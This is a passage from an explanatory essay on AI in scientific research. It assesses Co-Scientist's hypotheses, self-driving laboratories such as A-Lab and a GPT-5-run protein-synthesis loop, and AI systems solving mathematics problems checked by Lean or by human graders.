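One objection is that much of the answer was already in print. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (2023), by the same group, had shown that the elements need only a phage's tail. Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* reports that Google's Co-Scientist received that paper. The remaining step was to suppose that the tails could come from many kinds of phage. The team believed at the time that an element could use only the tails of phages infecting the same cell, and later learned that elements also pick up loose tails outside cells. Co-Scientist may have got the right answer because it did not account for a limit that the researchers had assumed.

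The materials the team supplied may also have helped the system. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), it received the research question, an introduction and a list of references. People who already knew the answer had written the introduction, and even a careful author may emphasise the facts that turned out to matter.

Penadés accepts that everything needed was already published in separate pieces, but credits the system with putting them together. *Sparks of original thought* quotes him as saying that the other four hypotheses on the list also made sense. His team had never thought of one of them and had started working on it. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons she was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge, though she regarded Google's study as more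 of a showcase.

Both sides can be right, because a hypothesis built from published pieces can still be useful to a laboratory that wants one soon. The team itself had published the key piece in January 2023, and a tool that suggested the next step then could have saved it some time.

But the popular comparison of two days with ten years is misleading, because the ten years included experiments that Co-Scientist didn't do. Some were the experiments behind the 2023 paper, which its answer relied on, and others showed that the hypothesis was true. A team that received its list of five plausible hypotheses without knowing the answer would still have had to test them. It would have needed three tests on average to reach the right one in random order, or one test if the right one was ranked first. That saving could be large when each test takes a year, but a single question can't show how often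 the best hypothesis is ranked first.

### What scientists think of AI's hypotheses

A much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), asked scientists to rate AI's ideas without testing them. The researchers started from 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, the background and the paper's hypotheses. The researchers discarded any puzzle or background that gave away the hypotheses, then gave the rest to 26 language models, each of which proposed as many hypotheses as the original paper contained.

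The scientists who wrote each paper received five of the AI hypotheses and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. In all, 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Average ratings were near the middle of the scale in every field and lowest in the social sciences.

Scientists mostly wanted to pursue ideas they thought likely to be true. A one-point rise in rated probability went with a rise of 0.31 in willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. If researchers use AI to generate more ideas and then pick the safest, they will test few of the long shots that gain most from better prediction in Weitzman's theory. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, even though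 they rated these hypotheses no lower. The respondents knew that the ideas came from AI, so the survey can't separate doubts about an idea from doubts about its source.

Bao and colleagues emphasise how rarely the models proposed a null hypothesis, a prediction that an expected effect is absent. Human authors did so in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. In 90.6% of the cases where human authors had predicted no effect, none of the models did. A gap of less than one percentage point will make little difference to most research. But null hypotheses matter when a field has come to believe something false, because somebody has to propose that the effect isn't there. The final trial of exenatide in Parkinson's disease supported the prediction of no effect.

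AI's weakness as a judge matters more widely because systems such as Co-Scientist rank their own ideas. When Bao and colleagues asked language models to rate the hypotheses, the ratings clustered a little above the middle of the scale, while experts gave weak ideas very low marks. No model's ratings correlated with the experts' above 0.35. The models also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than human-written ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI-written hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67, compared with 4.36 for the human-written ones.

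The models did better when they compared two ideas directly, as in Co-Scientist's tournament. In these comparisons, they agreed with the scientist's preference 53% to 61% of the time, versus 50% for guessing, though rewording the question could change their choice. Human experts also often disagreed, with two reviewers preferring the same paper in a pair only 61% of the time across 26,731 conference submissions. Bao and colleagues also trained a small model on the scientists' ratings, and in biology and the social sciences it matched their preferences 62% to 69% of the time. Such a model could help a scientist sort a long list of ideas, but it predicts which ideas experts prefer, and the experts in SciPredict were usually wrong about results.

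The audit covers ordinary language models that answered once. Bao and colleagues did not test Co-Scientist, whose rounds of criticism might produce better ideas.

### Asking several systems

A laboratory may gain little variety by asking several AI models for hypotheses instead of one. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies the full text of 102 papers and asked for new hypotheses that would extend the work. Hypotheses from different companies' models were almost as alike as repeated answers from a single model. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to 3.6. For the biology papers, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

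Bao and colleagues compared models with people and found a more encouraging pattern. Older chat models produced very similar hypotheses, but hypotheses from models that reason before they answer were about as varied as those from the human authors. This is compatible with the earlier result, since ten scientists who read the same paper might also think of the same three extensions. Agreement between several AI systems is weak evidence that an idea is good, because they draw on much the same literature.

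### Better tests and public registers

The leukaemia and fibrosis tests covered only proposals from near the top of Co-Scientist's list, so they can't show whether the ranking works. A laboratory could check by also testing low-ranked drugs, as the commenter on Blekhman's essay suggested, without telling the people who measure the results which drugs were ranked high. If 60% of top-ranked drugs kill leukaemia cells and 30% of low-ranked ones do, the laboratory would need about 42 drugs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing that many drugs is feasible on cells in a dish but not in clinical trials.

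A second weakness is that these tests were not fully independent. Google employees were among the researchers who reported the Stanford and Imperial results, and FutureHouse tested its own system. Google DeepMind began to open Co-Scientist to individual researchers in 2026, so laboratories with no stake in the outcome can now test it themselves.

Failures are harder to see than successes. In February 2025, Gottweis and Natarajan wrote in a figure caption that all the fibrosis treatments Co-Scientist had suggested showed promising activity. The full results, published that September, included the DNMT1 drug, which did not reduce scarring and harmed the cells. Google DeepMind also reports that researchers at more than 100 institutions helped develop and test the system, but its best-known results come from a handful of them. If 100 laboratories each tested five AI ideas and only 10% of such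 ideas worked, there would be a better than even chance that at least one laboratory saw three or more successes, and that laboratory would be the most likely to publish.

To deal with this, Bisht and colleagues propose a central public register where an AI system would have to record each hypothesis before anyone tested it in a simulation or an automated laboratory. Clinical trials are already registered in advance, which is why the planned length and start dates of the exenatide trials are on record. Registration is tedious for human scientists, but a software agent could do it automatically. Readers could then count how many ideas a system had proposed and how many had failed.

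A register would also provide data on failures for training prediction tools. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which a model trained partly on failed, unpublished attempts to make crystals chose better conditions for making new crystals than experienced chemists did.

Bisht and colleagues concede that it would be hard to get everyone to agree and comply. Patents are one likely obstacle. The Imperial team had kept its result secret to protect a patent, and a company is unlikely to publish its best drug ideas before testing them. A register could date-stamp each entry and keep it sealed until the test was over. Failures would still be counted, provided that companies had to unseal the entries for ideas that didn't work.

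## Automated laboratories

People tested Co-Scientist's and Robin's ideas by hand. In an automated laboratory, robots weigh powders, mix liquids, load furnaces and read instruments. The laboratory is closed-loop, or self-driving, when software also uses each result to choose the next experiment. It can save time by running each experiment faster and by needing fewer experiments, and these gains are worth measuring separately.

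Closed-loop laboratories are older than language models. *Genesis* (2024) describes the findings of two early "robot scientists", Adam and Eve, built by the same research group. Adam worked out the function of yeast enzymes that nobody had yet matched to their genes. Eve, built for early drug development, found that triclosan, an antibacterial in some toothpastes, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites, including drug-resistant ones.

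### How the loop works

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the cycle of an automated laboratory. Software models what the results so far imply, picks the next experiment and translates it into instructions for the robots. The robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the software updates its model and starts again.

Bayesian optimisation is a common way to pick the next experiment. A statistical model predicts the result of every untested recipe, with a margin of uncertainty, and a rule uses these predictions and margins to choose which recipe to test.

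Suppose a chemist wants to find the furnace temperature between 600 and 1,000 °C that gives the highest yield of a compound. A batch baked at 700 °C yielded 40%, and one at 900 °C yielded 60%. Before these results, the model predicted a yield of about 50% at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 20 points. In the model, yields at similar temperatures are correlated, with a correlation of 0.61 for temperatures 100 degrees apart and 0.14 for temperatures 200 degrees apart.

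A popular rule is to choose the experiment with the highest expected improvement. This is the average amount by which the next batch would beat the best one so far, counting a worse batch as zero. If the model predicts a yield μ with standard deviation s, and the best yield so far is b, the expected improvement is

(μ − b) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), where z = (μ − b)/s,

and Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the height of the standard bell curve at z.

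| Temperature | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Expected improvement (points) | Expected improvement after a 45% yield at 1,000 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 °C | 43% | 16 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 800 °C | 50% | 12 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 850 °C | 56% | 8 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 950 °C | 60% | 9 | 3.6 | Under 0.1 |
| 1,000 °C | 57% | 16 | 4.9 | Already tested |

The model predicts the highest yield at 950 °C, but the rule selects 1,000 °C, because the prediction there is less certain and a very good result is more likely. Suppose the robots bake that batch and it yields 45%. The model then predicts that the yield peaks below 900 °C, so the robots bake the next batch at 850 °C.

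A chemist could do this by eye for one temperature, but not for nine ingredients that affect one another. The method assumes that yields change smoothly, so if the compound formed only within a five-degree window, the model could miss it, much as the agents in Cang's simulation missed a narrow peak.

### How many experiments the loop saves

Researchers usually measure the saving by the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the loop needs. If random choice takes 60 experiments to find a good recipe and the loop takes 10, the factor is 6.

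*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that measured such gains. The reported gains ranged from a factor of 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tended to be larger when the recipe had more variables. The table below sorts the 33 factors in the review by reference method.

| Reference method | Number of factors | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
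| Random choice | 19 | 2 to 100 | 5 |
| Experiments spread evenly over all possible recipes | 6 | 2.5 to 61 | 35 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 1.4 to 20 | 6.5 |
| Human researchers | 2 | 1.3 and 1.3 | 1.3 |

These groups come from different studies of different materials, so the table can't prove that the reference method causes the gaps. One of the two human comparisons tested people against random choice instead of a learning loop, so only one factor compares a loop with people, which is the comparison a laboratory considering buying robots would care about.

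The number of experiments saved also depends on the target. In one project, an automated loop searched for the toughest design of a small printed structure, and the researchers also tested an evenly spaced grid of 600 designs. The loop needed 18 times fewer experiments than the grid when the target was the grid's best design, and 56 times fewer when the target was the loop's own best result.

The possible speedup depends partly on how hard the target is to find by chance. Random choice has an even chance of finding a recipe in the top 10% after about 7 experiments, and one in the top 1% after about 69. An automated loop has to run at least one experiment, so for the easier target it can cut the number of experiments by a factor of at most about 7. The record factor of 100 comes from a simulation in which 100 guided experiments matched 10,000 random ones.

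Only seven of the 33 factors come from studies that physically ran both campaigns. The others come from replays of old data or from simulations. Adesiji and colleagues found that only about 40% of the 111 papers on self-driving laboratories compared performance with any reference. A team whose loop did no better than guessing has little reason to publish the comparison, so the true median is probably below 6.

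Two of the studies they describe compare loops with people. In a simulated search for one temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the loop needed 10. In the other, 50 chemists and a Bayesian optimiser tried to raise the yield of a reaction with ten adjustable variables, using results that robots had already collected. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. The optimiser had overtaken them by the fifteenth experiment, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

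Adesiji and colleagues found that the advantage of an automated loop over random choice peaks at 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 50 to 100 for a recipe with five variables. A laboratory that can run only five experiments should therefore ask a chemist to choose them. Chemists who can run 50 to 100 in a week have much to gain from a loop, but a clinical researcher who can run one trial every few years has almost nothing to gain.

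Running experiments one after another can take longer than running many at once, so automated loops usually work in batches, which gives up some of the learning between experiments.

### A-Lab and its new materials

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, became the best-known automated laboratory after a 2023 paper in *Nature*. It tries to make compounds that computer models predict to be stable but that the project's database doesn't list as made. Software proposes a recipe learned from the literature, and robots mix and bake the powders. An instrument then measures the angles at which the product scatters X-rays, and software compares the resulting pattern with the one the target compound should produce. If the target is missing, A-Lab tries another recipe.

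The paper reported that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials in 17 days. Outside chemists soon questioned the results. Leeman and colleagues argued that the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable and that many of the products were already known. The predictions gave each element its own fixed position in the crystal, but in real materials two elements often share positions at random. A known compound with this kind of disorder can produce almost the same X-ray pattern as a predicted ordered one.

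In 2026, *Nature* published a correction to A-Lab's results. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that it upheld 36 of the 40 reported successes and marked four as inconclusive. The correction also narrowed the claim of novelty, from materials new to science to materials new to the prediction platform. That leaves 36 confirmed successes out of 57 targets, or 63% instead of 70%, which is still impressive for robots working without a chemist at the bench. The narrower novelty claim is more serious, because remaking known compounds quickly doesn't shorten the search for unknown ones.

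The robots took 17 days, but the correction took about two years. People could have checked the results sooner, but if an expert needed half a day to analyse each pattern properly, checking all 40 reported successes would have taken 20 working days, longer than the synthesis. Checking ten at random would have taken a week, with a 70% chance of including at least one of the four doubtful cases. A laboratory could routinely check a sample like this and examine the rest only if it found a problem.

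A material that a model predicts as new may already be known. Cheetham and Seshadri examined GNoME, Google DeepMind's large set of predicted crystals, and found little evidence of candidates that were at once new, credible and useful. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites a paper by Juelsholt whose title reports that MatterGen, a model that generates crystal structures, predicts compounds from its own training data. Checking each candidate against existing databases before trying to make it would take little work and could screen out known compounds, provided that the check recognises disordered versions of them.

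A-Lab has kept running. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that it now iterates at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, but doesn't explain how this was measured. When a rack jams or a powder runs out at night, the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert, checks the cameras and tries to fix the fault remotely. People still choose the direction of the research.

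### Cheaper proteins from GPT-5's recipes

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria, keep the extract that contains the protein-making machinery, and add DNA for the protein they want, along with salts, sugars and chemical building blocks. Finding a cheap mixture is hard because the ingredients affect one another.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave this problem to GPT-5, connected to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston. GPT-5, a language model, replaced both the statistical model and the rule for choosing experiments. It designed plates of 78 mixtures, each repeated four times, and a program rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots prepared the plates that passed, let the mixtures react for about 20 hours and measured how brightly each one glowed, since the test protein is fluorescent.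 GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round.

Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that they tested 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best mixture produced protein at $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best previously published recipe, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

GPT-5 was responsible for only part of that 40% saving. By the paper's figures, a litre of the new mixture cost about $390 less than the old one. Roughly $330 of this came from using less bacterial extract and DNA, whose amounts the standard protocol fixed for every mixture. GPT-5 found combinations of the cheaper ingredients that gave more protein from less extract.

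People also changed the experiment between rounds. In its notes on the first round, GPT-5 pointed out that identical mixtures gave very different results, and Ginkgo's staff altered several stock solutions to fix this. After the third round, they switched to a different DNA design and improved the extract. For the fourth, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the paper that described the previous best recipe. Costs and yields then improved sharply, but with so many changes at once, nobody can say how much each contributed. GPT-5 had suggested several of the ingredients in that paper before seeing it, which is some evidence that it wasn't simply copying.

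Smith and colleagues ran no reference campaign, so the experiment has no acceleration factor. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser working with the same robots, ingredients and number of plates would have been a natural comparison. In the first three rounds, they did test whether another language model, playing the part of a senior scientist, could pick the best designs by scoring each one. Top mixtures came from designs with both high and low scores, and costs kept falling in later rounds when the team chose designs at random, so the experiment couldn't show that the scoring helped.

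Mistakes in the Ginkgo laboratory were rare and easy to catch. Only two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed in the main campaign had fundamental flaws. In one, a unit conversion error meant that every well contained only two sugars, and no protein appeared. At A-Lab, by contrast, a wrong identification looked like a success. A glowing protein measured against known standards is hard to mistake for something else, so the Ginkgo laboratory could work fast with much less risk of accepting a false result.

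The plates were still an imperfect screen. The same mixtures produced several times as much protein in small tubes, probably because more oxygen reached them, and the mixtures ranked differently in the two formats. Of the six finalists, the cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield in the plates, 0.29 grams per litre. The finalist with the highest plate yield, 0.78 grams per litre, came second to last in tubes. The plate measurements were noisy and there were only six finalists, but a laboratory using only the plates would have picked a different winner.

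The winning approach does not always carry over to other proteins. The team tried one of its best mixtures on 12 others, and it produced enough of six to see on a standard gel. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that the results cover one main protein and one system, and that people had to improve the protocols and handle the reagents.

Each round took a month on average, although a reaction needs less than a day. Most of the remaining time went to work such as preparing materials, running dozens of plates and fixing problems, and some of that would take less time with practice. The last three rounds were faster, taking two months in total.

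### Yeast, semiconductors and cold measurements

In September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced a closed-loop system for research on brewer's yeast. Its robot, an updated version of Eve, now works with language models and logical reasoning software. The researchers supplied information on the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with the results of earlier studies. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that the system identified questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the outcomes and refined its understanding.

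This goes further than the Ginkgo loop, which searched for a better recipe without needing to explain why it worked. Ross King, the study's senior author and the creator of Adam and Eve, expects such systems to cut the time needed to explore complex questions. But the announcement doesn't report a hit rate or a comparison with human researchers, so the time saved is unknown. Yeast is also convenient to study because it grows overnight and experiments on it don't need approval from an ethics committee.

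Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, connected Google's Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor that grows thin materials from hot vapour. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model that reasons at length, adapted growth recipes to the equipment. Three semiconductors (molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide) grew as single layers on the first attempt.

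Writing the recipes took minutes instead of days, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Succeeding on the first try saves more time than that, because each failed growth requires another furnace run. Three successes in three tries are weak evidence, because a method that worked only 30% of the time would succeed three times in a row in about one of every 37 such tests. The system was also not compared with an experienced grower. All three materials were already well known, so the test was whether the system could adapt existing knowledge to a particular machine. The crystals from the fast recipes were smaller and less uniform than those from optimised ones, and Schmidgall said nobody yet knows whether the recipes would work in other laboratories.

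Co-Scientist took longer on a harder task in the same study, which was to find a safer way to make an MXene, a layered material that chemists normally produce with a hazardous etching step. After 25 rounds of human feedback, the reactor produced a layered material that resembled the target. Schmidgall and colleagues did not count this as a success, and they say that further experiments must confirm the material's atomic structure, the question A-Lab got wrong.

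Some of the clearest time savings come from automating measurements that run for days. In *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent*, Bauer, Whalen and colleagues (2026) had an agent operate instruments that measure how electrons move through extremely cold samples. Given brief instructions, the agent planned the measurements, ran them for up to six days at a time, analysed the data and wrote a report. It determined an energy that governs how electrons behave in molybdenum disulfide. The physicists didn't have to sit beside the instruments, although the instruments ran no faster than usual.

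### What robots can't take over

Robots do best with many small, similar experiments whose results an instrument can read. Liquids suit robots because machines can dispense them accurately. One system, Rainbow, used four robotic modules to run 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting nanocrystals, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*. Few automated laboratories work with solids, partly because powders clump, spill and have to go into very hot furnaces, according to *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026).

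Many useful solids, including some candidates for better batteries, react with air, so A-Lab's team built a second system inside a glovebox, a sealed cabinet filled with protective gas. The system made 352 samples, which language-model agents helped choose. It also measured the structure of each sample and how well it conducted ions, though these measurements were only partly automated.

Setting up a laboratory takes time that acceleration factors leave out. Early on, A-Lab's team had to make a fake finger so a robot could press the start button on a machine built for people. Researchers also rearrange equipment often, and each time someone has to rewrite its control code. In *Quantitative control and recording of materials-synthesis processes using an automated experimentation platform* (2026), a language-model agent writes that code from descriptions of the devices. It then shows the steps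 as a diagram so a person can check the procedure before the equipment runs.

*Self-Building Labs* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to build a virtual copy of a laboratory from design files, photographs and manuals, and then to generate workflows and control the equipment through the devices' own software. If this works reliably, automation could save time on a project of 50 experiments, rather than only on one of 5,000. For example, if setup takes 60 days and robots save a day per experiment, automating a project of 50 experiments adds 10 days. If setup takes only 10 days, automating the same project saves 40.

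Biological processes also limit how fast automated laboratories can work. The Ginkgo reactions took 20 hours whether a robot or a student mixed them, and the organoids in the Stanford fibrosis test needed more than two weeks. Robots can shorten a campaign by running many such tests in parallel, but each new round still has to wait for the results of the last. If each batch takes four weeks, the loop can complete only 13 rounds in a year.

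Animal studies are slower still, and none of the loops described here used animals. A robot could feed and weigh mice, but it could not make them age faster, and committees would still have to approve the work. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative, and the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as still often anecdotal. An automated laboratory could have tested more compounds related to exenatide in cells, but it would not have shortened a 96-week trial.

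### Public laboratories

Few universities can afford their own robots, so governments have begun to pay for shared ones. Google DeepMind's July 2026 essay lists several programmes. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of automated facilities. The Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science, will connect the Department of Energy's national laboratories with universities and AI companies. The United Kingdom has an £81 million Materials Innovation Factory and has asked researchers for ideas for automated laboratories.

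These figures cover spending and plans, and the essay reports no discoveries from any of them. A-Lab comes closest to being a public facility with a record, because it belongs to a national laboratory and uses its supercomputers. That record includes the 36 compounds and the correction.

Google DeepMind has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and pays some independent scientists to test hypotheses that its agents helped them produce. This funding could supply the outside tests that Co-Scientist has lacked, though DeepMind still chooses who receives it.

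A cheaper approach is to test the software in simulation before it controls any equipment. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, is testing an AI scientist called Albert on simulated problems. In one test, described in ARIA's *Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge*, Albert mixes 40 base compounds to make the best material it can within a budget. Researchers can compare many algorithms this way at almost no cost, but simulations leave out the jammed racks, noisy measurements and misread X-ray patterns that have caused trouble in real laboratories.

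Google DeepMind recommends that governments run shared robots as the Department of Energy runs its large instruments, with visiting scientists using central facilities. The drawback is that scientists would have to queue. Many already struggle to get time at such facilities, and even at Ginkgo, 20-hour reactions sometimes sat for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. If a researcher has to apply months ahead for a robot that could run the experiment in a day, the application takes up most of the time between idea and evidence. A shared laboratory could avoid this by keeping some slots open for small requests and accepting any experiment that passes an automatic safety and feasibility check, like the one that screened GPT-5's plates.

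## Fields where a computer can check the answer

In mathematics and much of computer science, the test of an idea is a computation, so a machine can run it in seconds and repeat it all night. Even an automated laboratory has to wait for furnaces and cell cultures. Since 2025, progress has been much faster in mathematics and computer science than in laboratory work.

### Why a tiny hit rate can be enough

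The average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that work, and a computer can make attempts very cheap. A chemist whose tests cost $1,000 each and work one time in ten pays an average of $10,000 per success. If a computer's attempts cost a hundredth of a cent each, a success costs an average of $1,000 even if only one attempt in ten million works.

When hits are this rare, a search is useful only if the check's false positive rate is far below the hit rate. Suppose one candidate in ten million is good and the check wrongly passes 1% of the bad ones. About 100,000 bad candidates then pass along with the good one, and somebody has to sort them by hand. Tests on cells make far too many errors for this, but an exact calculation can be accurate enough.

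Hadamard matrices can be much harder to find than to check. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), 668 rows had been the smallest unsettled size since 2005. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill in a grid of that size, but checking one means comparing about 223,000 pairs of rows, which takes a laptop less than a second. *FrontierMath* describes the research group Epoch AI's set of unsolved problems, which includes this one. Each problem comes with a program that can recognise a correct solution.

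### How Lean checks a proof

Most mathematical questions call for a proof, which is harder to check than a grid of numbers. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer check proofs, such as a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. Somebody writes the claim in Lean, using definitions from its shared library, Mathlib. "Even" means equal to twice some whole number.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof as code. The two numbers are 2m and 2n, and the proof has to supply a whole number whose double is their sum. It supplies m + n.
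3. A small program at Lean's core checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules. Since 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), it accepts the proof. If the proof had supplied m × n, Lean would have returned an error.
4. After an error, the AI system can revise the proof and resubmit it as often as it likes.
5. A person reads the claim, though not the proof, to make sure it is the intended one. Lean also flags any step marked "sorry", a placeholder for a missing argument.

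A computer can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, so an AI system that is wrong 999 times in 1,000 can still be useful. The website Left to Solve offers 57,410 open problems to anyone's AI agent and uses a proof checker to check the attempts. But only 1,939 of the problems, or 3.4%, already have a statement in Lean, so somebody still has to write one for each of the rest.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for better programs

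Some problems, such as packing as many boxes as possible into a lorry, have better and worse answers rather than a single right one. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, searches for programs that solve such problems.

1. A person supplies a starting program and a scoring function.
2. The software picks some of the best programs so far and gives them to language models.
3. The models rewrite parts of the code.
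4. A computer runs each new program and scores it, often on easy cases first so that hopeless versions waste little time.
5. The high scorers join the pool, along with some unusual programs that keep the search from getting stuck, and the cycle repeats.

A score, unlike Lean's yes or no, gives credit for partial progress, so a slightly better program can lead to a much better one. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) traces the approach to FunSearch, an earlier system that found improved methods for packing items into bins. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues tested the newer agent, AlphaEvolve, on more than 50 open mathematical problems (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. Google DeepMind has since used it to help design AI chips and to improve the analysis of genomic data.

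A computer check can also help where it can't settle the question. For a physics problem about gravitational radiation from cosmic strings, a Gemini model proposed formulas and wrote programs to test them numerically. The tests eliminated more than 80% of roughly 600 candidates before a person looked at them, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*.

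### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects more than 1,000 problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on the 700 that the site listed as open. One part of Aletheia proposes a solution, a second checks it and a third revises it, repeating until a solution passes the check or the attempts run out.

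Aletheia works in ordinary language, partly because only a tiny share of the mathematical literature exists in Lean. A language model's check can be wrong, so people had to grade the answers. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) reported every stage in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems posed | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker accepted | 212 |
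| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Mathematically correct | 63 |
| Correct, and an answer to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| New, at least in part | 5 |

Aletheia gave 200 gradable answers, of which 63 (31.5%) were correct and 13 (6.5%) were useful. The other 50 correct answers solved the wrong problem, usually because the site worded the problem badly or Aletheia misread a technical term. Eight of the useful answers matched solutions already in print. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) therefore warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, and adds that some of the 700 problems were never really open.

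Searching the literature took longer than any other step. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as the team found earlier work, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts only four. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had already answered one problem, though the paper's authors seemed unaware of this. Feng and colleagues say that the right expert could easily have solved any of the five, but the team found no published solutions to them, so the agent still saved someone the work.

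They also warn that reports of AI speeding up research tend to count the successes and leave out the time people spend on wrong answers. By their figures, people had to grade 15 answers for each useful one and 40 for each new one.

### First Proof

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a test of ten questions from their own research whose solutions they had not published. AI teams had about a week. Aletheia answered six questions and returned nothing for the other four. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts Google consulted unanimously judged five of the answers correct and judged the sixth correct by five votes to two.

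The team ran two versions of the agent and chose the better answer to each question, so human judgment played a part. On its own, one version got four of its six answers right and the other got five, a much better ratio than on the Erdős problems. Google had improved the underlying model and the software around it by then, but the questions were also different. Aletheia is designed to give no answer when it has no proof. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions in return for fewer wrong ones, since experts have little time for checking.

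Thirty mathematicians later met at Harvard University to grade a second batch. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one of four AI systems. One system, described in *ProofCouncil* (2026), solved six at about $350 per problem. A single query to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12 and solved four of the nine problems in the comparison. Each extra solution therefore cost roughly $1,500, which is cheap if it replaces a month of a mathematician's time.

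### Hundreds of results in a few months

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published an AI model's solutions to ten problems, with Lean proofs of all ten. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, no one had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least a decade. OpenAI put the total cost of finding the solutions at about $2,000, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That figure excludes the model's failed attempts at other major problems.

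A much larger release followed on 6 October. OpenAI had given an internal model about 4,000 open problems, and published 722 papers on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, an ordinary amount of correction for research mathematics. Complete Lean proofs came with 42% of the results.

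| Date | System | Problems attempted | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Aletheia | 700 Erdős problems | 5, some only in part | 0.7% |
| February 2026 | Aletheia | 10 First Proof questions | 6 | 60% |
| April 2026 | QED | 18 research projects | 5 | 28% |
| Mid-2026 | ProofCouncil | 10 First Proof questions, second batch | 6 | 60% |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's internal model | About 4,000 open problems | About 234 in full | 6% |

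The QED row comes from *QED* (2026), which describes an open-source team of AI agents that write proofs. The table doesn't show a steady trend because the problems differ widely in difficulty. The First Proof questions had known proofs, while the set of 4,000 included famous problems that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve.

Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's October results took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much, each full solution cost $1,700 to $17,000. A researcher on $60,000 a year earns that in roughly ten days to three and a half months. Few attempts succeeded, but failures were cheap and people never read most of them.

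One October paper made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, by ruling out exceptions in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out before. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge proved the full hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models.

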